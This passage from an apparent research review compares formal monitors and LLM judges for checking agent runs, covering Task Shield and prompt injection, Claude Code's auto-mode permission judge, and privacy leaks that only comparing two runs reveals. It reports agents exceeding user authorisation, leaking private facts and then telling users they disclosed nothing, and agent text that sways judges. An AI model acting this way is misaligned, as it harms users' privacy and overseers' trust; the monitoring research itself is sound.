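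The models are also old for late 2026, so a decline starting at a gap of ten steps does not establish a limit on current judges. Newer models still had trouble with order when acting as agents. In July 2026, Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on procedures with 2 to 50 required tool calls. Of six kinds of rule, the one about the overall order of calls had the lowest pass rate for every model. However, a model can fail to follow a rule as an agent even if it would apply that rule correctly as a judge.

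*FormalJudge* (2026) gives evidence for a similar division of work on other tasks. An LLM breaks the user's intent into small constraints, and formal tools check whether the run satisfies them. This method improved on LLM judges by an average of 16.6% across three benchmarks covering safety, compliance with constraints and deception by agents. As with any translated specification, a run can pass the check and still violate the user's intent if the LLM wrote the wrong constraints.

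### Judges on short customer-service runs

A small judge can do well on order rules when runs are short. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a support desk where an agent handles refund requests. A script produced 100 correct six-step runs. Another program made 300 faulty runs, each by introducing a single fault into a correct run and replaying the calls so that the tools' replies matched the new actions.

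A conventional program checked eight rules:

1. Every argument that the program traces comes from the request or an earlier tool reply.
2. The agent looks up an order before checking its eligibility.
3. The agent confirms eligibility before a refund.
4. The refund is for the authorised amount.
5. The order belongs to the verified customer.
6. The order has not already been refunded.
7. The run contains exactly one reply to the customer, at the end.
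8. The run contains a refund or an escalation to a person.

The LLM judges used two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters (14B) and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion (8B). One 14B judge received only the request and the final reply. Another received every step and had to check each one against the written procedure. The 8B judge had the same task as the second. A fifth judge took a majority vote of three samples from the 14B step-by-step judge, and performed about as well as a single pass. The table shows the share of runs that the other four flagged:

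| Type of run | Eight rules | 14B, reply only | 14B, every step | 8B, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 0% | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Invented argument | 100% | 34% | 100% | 94% |
| Refund without eligibility check | 100% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Refund of the wrong amount | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Stopped too early | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Invented promise in the reply | 0% | 50% | 18% | 100% |
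| Correct run (false alarm) | 0% | 33% | 0% | 100% |

The 8B judge's high scores mean little, because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. The figures for the judge that read only the reply are also misleading. In the first four rows, the faulty run ends with the same reply as the correct run it came from. The judge received identical input both times, so the fault could not have caused its flags.

Mohammadi therefore measures paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. A judge that gets the same input from both runs is equally likely to flag each, so the expected difference is zero. The reply-only judge's measured difference was zero for each of these four fault types, although it had apparently detected up to 76% of the faults. The difference was 100 percentage points for the 14B judge that checked every step.

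This result may not conflict with the poor performance of judges in the TRAC study, because the tasks were quite different. Mohammadi's correct runs had six steps, while the smaller models in the artificial tests began to fail at gaps of about ten. Mohammadi's judge also had to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and it had to find one fault in a run, whereas the judges in IPC-Trucks had to find every violation of 27 rules.

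One hundred correct runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no alarms in 100 runs, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, if 5% of real runs contained a fault, only 55% of the judge's alarms would be correct.

How many faults the judge caught also depended on its instructions. In a later test, Mohammadi showed the 14B judge every step but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. It still flagged every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but it caught only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong-tool faults.

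### A sequence rule that was too strict

The eight-rule checker missed every wrong-tool fault because none of its rules covered them. In these runs, the agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. After seeing this result, Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule that requires the script's exact sequence: identify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund or escalate, and reply. This rule caught all 50 wrong-tool faults and flagged none of the correct runs.

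Mohammadi then had Qwen2.5 14B operate the support desk in 60 runs. The original checker passed 47, but the ninth rule flagged 27 of those 47. In 25 of the 27, the agent escalated the case more than once. In 17, it escalated without checking eligibility, and in 2 it looked up the customer twice. Some runs deviated in more than one way. A looser version of the rule, which allowed extra calls as long as the required ones came in order, still flagged the 17 runs without an eligibility check.

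Whether those 17 alarms are false is debatable. The written procedure requires the agent to confirm eligibility before moving money, and escalating a case doesn't move money. But the procedure also reserves escalation for customers who are not eligible, and an agent can't know whether a customer is eligible without checking. The repeated escalations are untidy, but no written instruction forbids them.

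The ninth rule passed its first test because it came from the same script as the correct runs. Those runs all followed one route, so they couldn't show that the rule would reject other acceptable routes. A narrower formula states the central requirement without prescribing a route, where *eligible* means that a check has confirmed eligibility:

□(*refund* → ◆*eligible*)

This would catch a refund issued without a check, but not a failure to read the policy. To catch that failure too, a developer has to add a separate requirement and decide whether it also applies before an escalation.

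Elkoussy and Perez also derive rules from a correct example run. Each rule has a weight, and an agent's compliance score is the share of the total weight that belongs to rules it didn't break. An agent that breaks rules weighing 3 out of a total of 12 scores 0.75. Using an example run this way is reasonable in their benchmark, where the prompt prescribes a procedure. But in a task with several acceptable routes, an agent could lose points for choosing a different one from the example.

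Of the 60 runs, the checker flagged 13, all because the agent stopped too early. The 14B judge read every step but flagged only 6 of these 13, although in the same session it caught 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had introduced artificially. In the seven runs it missed, the agent looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a resolution. The reply did not affect the checker's result, because the checker only looked for a refund or an escalation in the log.

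The judge also flagged 4 of the 47 runs that the checker passed, and each of those 4 contained a repeated call. The checker's verdicts defined the 13 failures, so this comparison can't show how many failures the checker missed. It suggests that a developer should use simple rules for requirements that can be stated exactly, even if a judge performs almost perfectly on artificial faults.

### Cost, delay and repeatability

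Mohammadi ran the judges on one workstation and recorded their time and token use. In October 2026, two of the judges ran again on the same 400 runs, with the same model and settings but a newer version of the software that serves the model:

| Judge | Seconds per run | Tokens per run | Same verdict in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rules | 0.0 | 0 | Deterministic program |
| 14B, reply only | 3.5 | 710 | 289 of 400 |
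| 14B, every step | 10.4 | 1,404 | 392 of 400 |
| 8B, every step | 1.5 | 1,009 | Not rerun |
| 14B, three votes | 30.2 | 4,255 | Not rerun |

These differences arose even though Mohammadi had set the model to always choose the most probable next token, which should make its output as repeatable as possible. The reply-only judge's false alarms on correct runs fell from 33 to 23 out of 100. Developers should therefore retest a judge after updating the serving software, even if the model has not changed.

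Taking three votes tripled the cost without a measurable gain in accuracy. Voting can correct errors that vary between samples, but many of the judge's errors were consistent. In 32 of its 42 misses on invented promises, none of the three samples flagged the run.

The times in the table are for judging a finished run once. A gate requires a verdict before every call. If an LLM judge rereads the whole log each time, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 events over a 100-event run, counting repeats, although software can avoid some of this work by storing intermediate results. A formal monitor reads each event once and keeps only the formula that the rest of the run must satisfy.

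The labeller may add to that computation. Mohammadi's checker needs no LLM because its tool calls have named fields that a program can read. TRAC's labeller calls an LLM to interpret the agent's text, and if it needs the conversation history, its input grows as a judge's does. A developer can limit the added computation by using ordinary code for structured calls and an LLM only for free text.

### Explaining a verdict

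TRAC supports each verdict with a "witness", a list of the steps that changed the formula. Each entry contains the input, the output, the facts assigned by the labeller and the formula that remained. If TRAC missed an unapproved payment because the labeller had marked "OK, let me check my calendar first" as a confirmation, the witness would show the message next to the wrong label. A reviewer could then find the mistake, which the monitor could not detect.

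An LLM judge can explain its verdict in ordinary language, but the explanation may be wrong. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge gave the wrong type for 74 of the 257 faults it detected. It was more reliable at locating faults. Excluding runs that stopped too early, where the fault is a missing action, it named the exact step in all 209 faulty runs it detected.

When the judge missed a fault, its explanation could also be falsely reassuring. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although no tool reply mentioned one. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and reported 92% confidence. In 11 of the 41 cases where it missed an invented promise, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it. Mohammadi also cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached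 its verdict.

The remaining formula can also help an agent avoid a violation. A 2025 workshop paper by Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, in *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems*, had already proposed monitors that predict violations and intervene. In the 2026 version, TRAC samples several ways the agent might continue over the next three steps and estimates the risk of a violation. If the risk is too high, it can intervene in one of three ways:

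- It samples five outputs and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the requirement at risk to the agent's prompt in plain language.
- It takes the next action from a copy of the model that has instructions to follow the rules but not to complete the task.

The researchers tested each method in 40 runs per environment. The size of the benefit varied, but for every combination of model and environment, at least one method reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. Agents received the full list of rules at every step even without these interventions, so a reminder about the particular rule at risk could help where the list had not.

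TRAC's predictions are limited for agents that depend on tools, because it samples future steps with no input from the environment, including tool replies. A booking agent's next action may depend on the fares that a search returns, and a prediction made before the search can't take them into account.

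## Instructions that need a judgement of meaning

"Nothing awful", the last demand in the trip request, is easier to apply than to define. Most people would reject a trip that leaves at 3 a.m. and includes a seven-hour wait in a closed station, but few could list in advance everything that makes a trip awful, partly because the features interact. A 5:40 a.m. departure may be fine on a direct train but not on a trip with two changes, and a user may accept the changes to save $200.

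If *awful*(*x*) means that this user would find trip *x* awful, the rule is □∀*x* (*book*(*x*) → ¬*awful*(*x*)), a safety property that a gate can check before each booking. The whole difficulty is deciding whether *awful*(*x*) is true, because the labeller has no fixed test for it.

Rules can depend on meaning in different ways, which call for different checks:

- **Vague words.** A developer can sometimes replace a vague word with a measurable stand-in. For "awful", that could be a limit of one change and a two-hour wait.
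- **Content.** To decide whether an email to a hotel is polite, or whether the fare conditions support the agent's claim that a ticket is refundable, a person or a model has to read the text. Kekatos and colleagues call such policies "content-semantic" and place them outside the scope of their formal monitoring.
- **Relevance.** Opening an account with the railway may serve the booking, while signing up for its newsletter does not. The difference depends on the task.

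### What a measurable stand-in loses

The user can read and correct limits on changes and waiting times, and a monitor applies them the same way every time. But these rules only approximate what the user meant, so an agent can satisfy them without giving the user what they wanted.

Elkoussy and Perez tested a stand-in for the demand that an answer rest on evidence. They asked agents which file defines a given function or class in one of 16 Python code repositories. The agents could list folders and open files. The formal test narrows their check on the names and file paths in a final answer, so that each one must match something in the files the agent opened:

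∀*e* (*in_answer*(*e*) → *in_opened_files*(*e*))

A refusal such as "I don't know" passes this test because it contains no names to check. When the researchers told the agents to answer only from files they had read and otherwise to refuse, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that passed rose by 11.6 percentage points. But 71.4% of its passing answers, and 91.7% of Qwen3.5-397B's, were refusals, which may be honest but don't tell the user where the function is.

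A developer could also require the answer to name a file. That would exclude refusals, but not wrong answers that name a file the agent opened. Such answers were common with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Under the same strict instructions, 54.7% of its answers passed the test, but only 4.1% both passed and were correct. Few of the passing answers were refusals.

### Agreement between a formal test and a judge

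Elkoussy and Perez also gave an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the question, the trace and the answer from each of 1,917 runs. The judge had to decide whether the trace supported every factual claim in the answer. It accepted 6.4% of the answers, while the formal test accepted 20.9%. The two gave the same verdict in 77.6% of runs. From these three figures, one can work out roughly how the verdicts overlapped:

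| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal test accepts | 2.4% | 18.5% | 20.9% |
| Formal test rejects | 4.0% | 75.1% | 79.1% |
| Total | 6.4% | 93.6% | 100% |

Nearly all the agreement comes from answers that both rejected. Cohen's kappa (κ) is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with *p*ₑ, the agreement expected if the two verdicts were independent but kept the same acceptance rates:

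κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₑ is 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936, or about 0.754, so κ is (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or about 0.09. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. A judge that rejected every answer without reading it would have matched the formal test 79.1% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the real judge, but its κ would be 0.

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats passing the formal test as necessary but not sufficient. The overlap does not support this, because more than half of the answers the judge accepted had failed the formal test.

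The low kappa is less surprising because the formal test checks where the names in an answer came from, while the judge checks whether the trace supports the claims. If an agent opens the wrong file and then names it as the answer, the formal test accepts the answer, but a careful judge should reject it. The formal test rejects a path that the agent saw only in a folder listing, but the judge can accept it because its instructions allow any tool result as evidence. The judge may also use information about popular libraries that is not in the trace.

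No person labelled the answers as supported or unsupported, so the comparison can't show which method was right more often. Dantas and colleagues count reliance on LLM judges without human labels as one reason to rate a study at high risk of bias.

### Does an action serve the task?

A task-alignment judge checks relevance, by asking whether each step serves the user's goal. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, developed one as a defence against planted instructions like those in AgentDojo, an attack known as prompt injection. Such an instruction can look harmless, so Task Shield does not ask whether it is dangerous. It works as follows:

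1. An LLM extracts the instructions from each message. Those in the user's messages become the list of goals.
2. For every other instruction, including each proposed tool call, the LLM gives a score from 0 to 1 for its contribution to each goal.
3. The software adds up the scores. If the total for a tool call is 0, it blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's goals.

An action can score well without completing the task. If the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free gets a high score. If the user asks the agent to share a budget without saying where it is, searching recent files gets a medium score as a reasonable attempt.

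In December 2024, Jia and colleagues reported results for Task Shield on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and judge. Under the strongest attack they tried, Task Shield cut the attacker's success rate from 47.7% to 2.1% and raised the share of user tasks completed from 50.1% to 69.8%. They used one benchmark, one family of models and one attempt per task.

Later tests were less favourable. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) introduces 89 tasks in which an agent must use one piece of information it finds and ignore an unrelated instruction beside it. In one, the user asks the agent to recover missing data from a database. A file contains a useful note about a corrupted log and a request to save the operating system's version number.

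With GPT-5.4 mini, Task Shield reduced how often the agent followed the unrelated instructions from 65% to 7%, while the share of tasks it solved fell only from 36% to 33%. The benefit did not appear with two other models, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen-3.6. Task Shield uses the agent's own model as the judge, so a model that can't tell the two kinds of text apart when acting as the agent can't do so as the judge either. Another defence, which rewrites suspicious tool output, reduced unrelated actions to 3% but cut solved tasks to 1%, because it removed the useful notes too.

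### Relevance and permission

An action can serve the task even if the user hasn't permitted it. A seat upgrade contributes something to a trip, so Task Shield would probably score it above 0 and let the agent buy it.

Anthropic therefore applies a stricter test in Claude Code's "auto mode", where a judge decides on permission prompts in the user's place. The judge must determine whether the user authorised an action, not just whether the action relates to the goal. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recorded the launch on March 24, 2026.

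In Anthropic's tests, the judge blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. One user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the change's recorded history.

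With a judge, nobody has to foresee each case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control. The judge identified the mismatch and blocked the action. A formal rule could forbid that role, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand, and the rule might also block the role when another request needed it.

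### Agreement with human raters

People can agree well on whether an action serves a task. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, collected 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen. Three people labelled each action as aligned with the user's intent or as one of three kinds of misalignment. Their agreement was 0.84 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. Many of the runs contained a successful attack or an unwanted subtask that the researchers had inserted, so agreement on ordinary borderline actions may be lower.

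Ning and colleagues compared these labels with the verdicts of Task Shield and of their own judge, DeAction. DeAction quickly approves actions that clearly fit the task. For the rest, it looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's goal. The table gives the range across four underlying models, with kappa calculated from the published results:

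| Judge | Flagged actions that were misaligned | Misaligned actions flagged | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | 51–61% | 69–89% | 0.15–0.36 |
| DeAction | 73–90% | 63–86% | 0.52–0.71 |

Because 44% of the actions were misaligned, a judge that flagged every action would have been right 44% of the time. Task Shield did only somewhat better. The researchers had adapted it from tool calls to screens, so it may do better in its original setting. DeAction came closer to the human raters but still made mistakes, some because it judged relevance to the task too narrowly.

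Misaligned actions are likely to be much rarer in everyday use. The most precise version of DeAction flagged about 6.8% of aligned actions and 76.8% of misaligned ones. If one action in 100 were misaligned, about one in ten of its alarms would be correct.

Careful raters are also a higher standard than a user in the middle of a project, so a judge that falls short of them can still catch far more dangerous commands than people who are clicking through prompts. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, each tester received one clearly dangerous command among routine permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the auto mode judge blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful.

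### Wording and structure

A judge's verdicts depend on how a developer puts the question. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* argues that judges without explicit criteria apply inconsistent standards from one run or model to the next. Its tests covered 11 models and two benchmarks. A plain LLM judge made errors on 44.3% of misaligned traces in one benchmark and 32.4% in the other. The researchers then divided the judgement into narrower questions:

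- Does the chosen tool fit a step of the task?
- Can each argument be traced to the request or to earlier results?
- Does the request, in context, have only one reasonable interpretation?

The error rates on misaligned traces fell to 2.1% and 18.7%. The question about the tool exposes mistakes such as proposing to send Daniel $30 when the user asked the agent to request $30 from him. The paper expresses this question as a formula, in which a tool is justified if some subtask *s* contributes to the request and the tool's documentation is relevant to *s*. The formula organises the judgement, but a model still has to decide what "contributes" and "relevant" mean in each case.

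Anthropic's auto mode shows how much the final instruction can matter. The judge first answers yes or no, with an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully. The first step alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the unauthorised actions. With both steps, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The developer therefore sets the balance between false alarms and misses partly by how they word the prompt.

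### What the judge reads

Text can also influence a judge in ways the developer did not intend, for example when an agent writes that the user "implicitly approved" an action or a web page contains instructions aimed at the judge. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and all tool results from the judge's input, leaving only the user's messages and the tool calls. The judge was worse at detecting unauthorised actions when its input included the explanations and tool results. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the judge blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

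Google made a similar choice for Chrome's agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic" that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. Parker gives no error rates.

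Isolation removes evidence the judge may need. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 123, Anthropic's judge can't tell whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up. Isolation also can't fully protect a judge that evaluates content. To decide whether an email is polite, the judge has to read the email, which may include text the agent copied from an attacker's message.

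The user is the best judge of "nothing awful", and has already told the agent to ask before paying. The agent can include the full itinerary in that question, with the changes and waiting times, and a monitor can check that those details are there. People may read such a question more carefully than a routine prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action.

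## Violations that no single run reveals

The trip request contains the sentence "Don't let anyone learn why I'm going." Suppose the reason is a hospital appointment, which the agent has read about in the user's calendar. The agent could reveal this in a message. *Capable but Careless* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three employees into a status update for a colleague. This kind of leak appears in the run's trace, so a monitor that reads the message can find it.

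The agent could also choose an option that names the reason, such as a discount fare for hospital visitors. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do this. The agents read a private fact on one website and then did a task on another, which offered one option for each possible fact and a general option that worked equally well. In one task, the agent learned the user's trade union and then registered the user for a community event. The user had told it not to reveal personal details to any website, but it registered through the union in 90.3% of sessions.

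Across all the tasks and six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, agents chose the option that matched the secret in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user it had disclosed nothing. A monitor that is given the secret can still catch these leaks in a single run by forbidding every option that names the secret.

A leak of private information is harder to detect when it occurs through a choice between equally acceptable options. Suppose two trains to Chicago both cost $94 and arrive before noon. The agent books the 7:40 when the user is going to a hospital appointment and the 7:05 when the user is visiting a friend. Either booking is fine, and neither mentions a hospital, but anyone who knows the pattern can infer the reason for the trip from the ticket. Someone can detect the pattern only by comparing two runs that differ only in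 that reason.

### Properties of sets of runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed a theory of such requirements in *Hyperproperties*. They model a system as the set of all its possible traces, and a system satisfies an ordinary property if every trace in the set does. A hyperproperty is a set of systems, and therefore a set of sets of traces. For example, "the mean response time in each run is under one second" is an ordinary property. "The mean response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty that no ordinary property can express, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the other runs.

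The best-known hyperproperty is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that commands from users with access to secrets have no effect on what users without access observe. For the trip, it means that what an outsider can observe must not depend on the reason.

LTL cannot express this, because its formulas describe one trace at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) therefore introduces HyperLTL, which can refer to several traces at once. A simple rule for the trip, with π and π′ standing for any two runs, would be:

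∀π ∀π′ (□*same_inputs*(π, π′) → □*same_actions*(π, π′))

Here *same_inputs* means the two runs match at this step in everything the agent receives except the reason, and *same_actions* means they match in everything outsiders can observe.

Clarkson and Schneider also extend safety to hyperproperties. Every violation of a safety hyperproperty includes a finite set of finite traces that no acceptable system could produce together, which plays the role of the single bad prefix in ordinary safety. If the set never needs more than *k* traces, the hyperproperty is *k*-safety, so ordinary safety is the case *k* = 1. The rule for the trip is 2-safety because two runs, the hospital run with the 7:40 train and the friend run with the 7:05 train, are enough to show a violation.

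Some versions of noninterference are not *k*-safety properties for any *k*. One version, for nondeterministic systems, requires that if a system can produce two given traces, it can also produce certain others. No finite set of runs can refute this, because a later run might produce a missing trace.

Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who can see several traces by restarting the system at any time. They prove that a *k*-safety hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies running side by side. A formal monitor could therefore check the rule for the trip if it received both runs as one combined trace. In ordinary use, however, an agent books the trip only once, so the monitor would have only one of the two runs.

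### Five parts of an authorisation

Many systems check an agent's actions one at a time. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, examined in October 2026 whether such checks can enforce everything a user has authorised. They divide an authorisation into five parts, shown here with examples from the trip:

| Part | Requirement | Example | Can one trace show a violation? |
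|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Actions stay within the user's task | The agent does not cancel another trip | Yes |
| Purpose | Disclosures depend only on information the purpose authorises | The choice of train does not depend on the reason | No |
| Provenance | Outputs do not come from forbidden sources | A stranger's email does not supply the payee | Yes |
| Consent | Disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, singly and in total | The agent reveals only the agreed travel dates | Yes |
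| Delegation | An agent renews delegated authority before using it | A second agent checks that it may still pay | Yes |

The "yes" for provenance covers rules about the recorded path of a piece of data. Checking a stricter rule about what the data influences also requires comparing two runs. A monitor can approximate that check by tracking labelled data, though this causes some false alarms.

The purpose requirement compares any two traces *t* and *t*′. It uses three functions:

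- *low*(*t*) is the request and the other inputs that are not secret.
- *D*(*hi*(*t*)) is the part of the private information that the purpose authorises the agent to use.
- α(*obs*(*t*)) is the part of the agent's disclosures that matters to the policy.

If *low*(*t*) = *low*(*t*′) and *D*(*hi*(*t*)) = *D*(*hi*(*t*′)), then α(*obs*(*t*)) must equal α(*obs*(*t*′)).

In the paper's example, a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting. The assistant may share when the user is free or busy, but not why. *D* therefore keeps the free and busy times and drops the reasons. Consider two runs:

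| | Run *a* | Run *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a time for a team meeting | The same |
| Free and busy times | Slots 10 and 11 are free | The same |
| Hidden reason for a busy slot | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Each run is acceptable by itself because the assistant offers a free slot and gives no reason. Together, the runs violate the purpose requirement because the assistant's offer changes when only the hidden reason is different.

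A poor choice of *D* or α can make an analysis falsely indicate a leak. Pandey and colleagues compared 80 scheduling runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their first analysis seemed to show a strong hidden signal. When they read the raw outputs, they saw that the agent had offered the same slots whatever the reason. Their program had been counting a word that happened to vary between the two conditions. When they limited α to what the policy covered, they found no leaks, which puts the true rate at 3.7% or less with 95% confidence.

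### Why one run is never enough

The paper's central theorem is that a monitor of single traces that never raises a false alarm about purpose detects no purpose violations at all. The proof is short:

1. Take any trace *t*, and imagine a system that can produce only *t*. The only comparison available is between *t* and itself. Its disclosures equal themselves, so the system satisfies the purpose requirement.
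2. An alarm on *t* would therefore be a false alarm.
3. Since *t* could be any trace, a monitor without false alarms can never raise an alarm. It stays silent on both runs of every violating pair.

Any single-trace monitor that catches a purpose violation must therefore also flag some acceptable trace. The proof holds even with a more capable model or a more detailed log of the run.

Pandey and colleagues use another theorem to answer an objection to the second step. The objection is that an alarm seems right if the agent really does let the reason affect its choices, even though a harmless agent could have produced the same trace. Suppose the monitor observes an offer of slot 11. A harmless agent might offer that slot whatever the reason, while a leaking agent might offer it only when the user has an interview. Both can produce the observed run, so any fixed verdict on it is wrong about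 one of them.

LLM agents complicate the requirement further, because their choices can be random. An agent that picks at random between two free slots leaks nothing, but two of its runs may differ. The sensible requirement is therefore that each disclosure has the same probability whatever the hidden reason. No finite number of runs can prove this, so even a monitor that compares runs gets only statistical evidence.

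### Nine judges, with one run and with two

Pandey and colleagues tested nine LLM judges, which they accessed in June 2026, on ten scenarios like the calendar example. They ran each scenario three times. A judge first decided on each action of a run separately. The same model then received both runs and had to decide whether they revealed a violation. In the table, each figure is out of 30:

| Judge | Blocked a step in the leaking scenario | Blocked a step in a harmless control | Detected the leak from both runs |
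|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Qwen3.7-max and Qwen3-30B (each) | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 | 1 | 30 |

All nine judges blocked a message to an outsider 30 times out of 30 when an instruction planted in a tool's output led to it, so they were not approving everything. Kimi's three blocks probably reflect general caution, since it also blocked a harmless step once. Llama's 17 detections show that a second run makes a leak detectable but doesn't guarantee a judge will detect it.

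The experiment has no control in which a judge compares two harmless runs, so it can't show how many false alarms the comparison would cause. A judge that called every pair a leak would also have scored 30.

Pandey and colleagues also surveyed six kinds of safeguard, including human approval of each tool call, Task Shield, and systems that track private data. None compares two runs made for the same purpose. The researchers relied on the published designs and did not run the safeguards, but the theorem covers any single-run monitor, however well built.

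### Disclosures that add up within one run

A leak can consist of several harmless-looking disclosures and still be visible in a single trace. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) calls this kind of leak "compositional leakage". In its example, a calendar entry, an earlier conversation and later recommendations each look harmless, but together they reveal that someone is undergoing medical treatment.

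If the user limits how much the agent may disclose in total, the rule is □(*total_disclosed* ≤ *limit*). This is a safety property, and its shortest bad prefix ends with the disclosure that takes the total over the limit. A gate can enforce it by keeping a running total.

Pandey and colleagues tested this on a calendar task with Qwen3-30B as the agent, using 60 runs for each kind of guard:

| Guard | Runs that exceeded the limit |
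|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Checks each action against the declared purpose | 20 |
| Keeps a running total of disclosures | 0 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. Checking actions separately did not help because each disclosure fitted the purpose. The running total stopped every violation and blocked none of the 120 control runs. Another agent, Gemma 4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

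A running total has to begin with the first action and cover every route by which information can leave. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) examined 970 runs of several agents working together. Excluding tool calls and memory, agents had disclosed something private in about 2% of runs by the first turn and in 32% by the twentieth. Of the 311 first disclosures, 188 came between the first turn and the third. Agents also disclosed private information in tool-call arguments and in notes saved to memory, which a monitor that reads only messages would miss.

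Counting time slots is easy, but deciding which combinations of facts would reveal a hospital appointment is much harder. A developer must either list these combinations in advance or have a judge read everything disclosed so far.

### How much a single run can tell

The theorem by Pandey and colleagues concerns monitors that never raise a false alarm, but many useful monitors do raise some. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives an upper limit on the balanced accuracy of such monitors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaking runs that a monitor blocks and the share of clean runs that it approves. A monitor that blocks everything or approves everything scores 50%.

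Let *P*₀ be the probability distribution of traces from clean runs and *P*₁ the distribution from leaking runs. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of traces. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no traces in common. If *A* is the set of traces that the monitor approves, then:

balanced accuracy = ½[*P*₀(*A*) + (1 − *P*₁(*A*))]

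= ½ + ½[*P*₀(*A*) − *P*₁(*A*)]

≤ ½ + ½TV

The last step holds because TV is at least the difference for the set *A*. A monitor reaches the limit if it approves exactly the traces more likely to come from a clean run.

For example, suppose that a clean agent picks one of the two Chicago trains at random, while the leaking agent takes the 7:40 for a hospital appointment and the 7:05 for a visit to a friend. Both reasons are equally common. If the trace contains only the ticket, both agents book each train half the time. TV is then 0, and no monitor can do better than 50%. If the trace also contains the reason, the probabilities are:

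| Reason and train | Clean agent | Leaking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 7:05 | 25% | 0% |
| Hospital, 7:40 | 25% | 50% |
| Friend, 7:05 | 25% | 50% |
| Friend, 7:40 | 25% | 0% |

The two middle rows together have a probability of 50% for the clean agent and 100% for the leaking one, so TV is 0.5 and the limit is 75%. A monitor can reach that limit by blocking those two combinations, which catches every leaking run but also blocks half of the clean ones. This requires someone to have already compared earlier runs and discovered which combinations the leaking agent produces.

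### How far judges fell below the limit

Xu measured how close LLM judges come to this limit, using a simulated AI service with many customers. A customer asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states a value. In a leak, the value belongs to another customer. Xu could set TV exactly. When TV is 0, clean and leaked values are drawn in the same way from the same pool, so nothing in the exchange indicates a leak. When TV is 1, the leaked value is always of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address.

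The nine judge models were no longer new, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). When TV was 0, they scored about 50%, the best possible result. When TV was 1, they averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program that checked whether the value fitted the requested field scored 100%.

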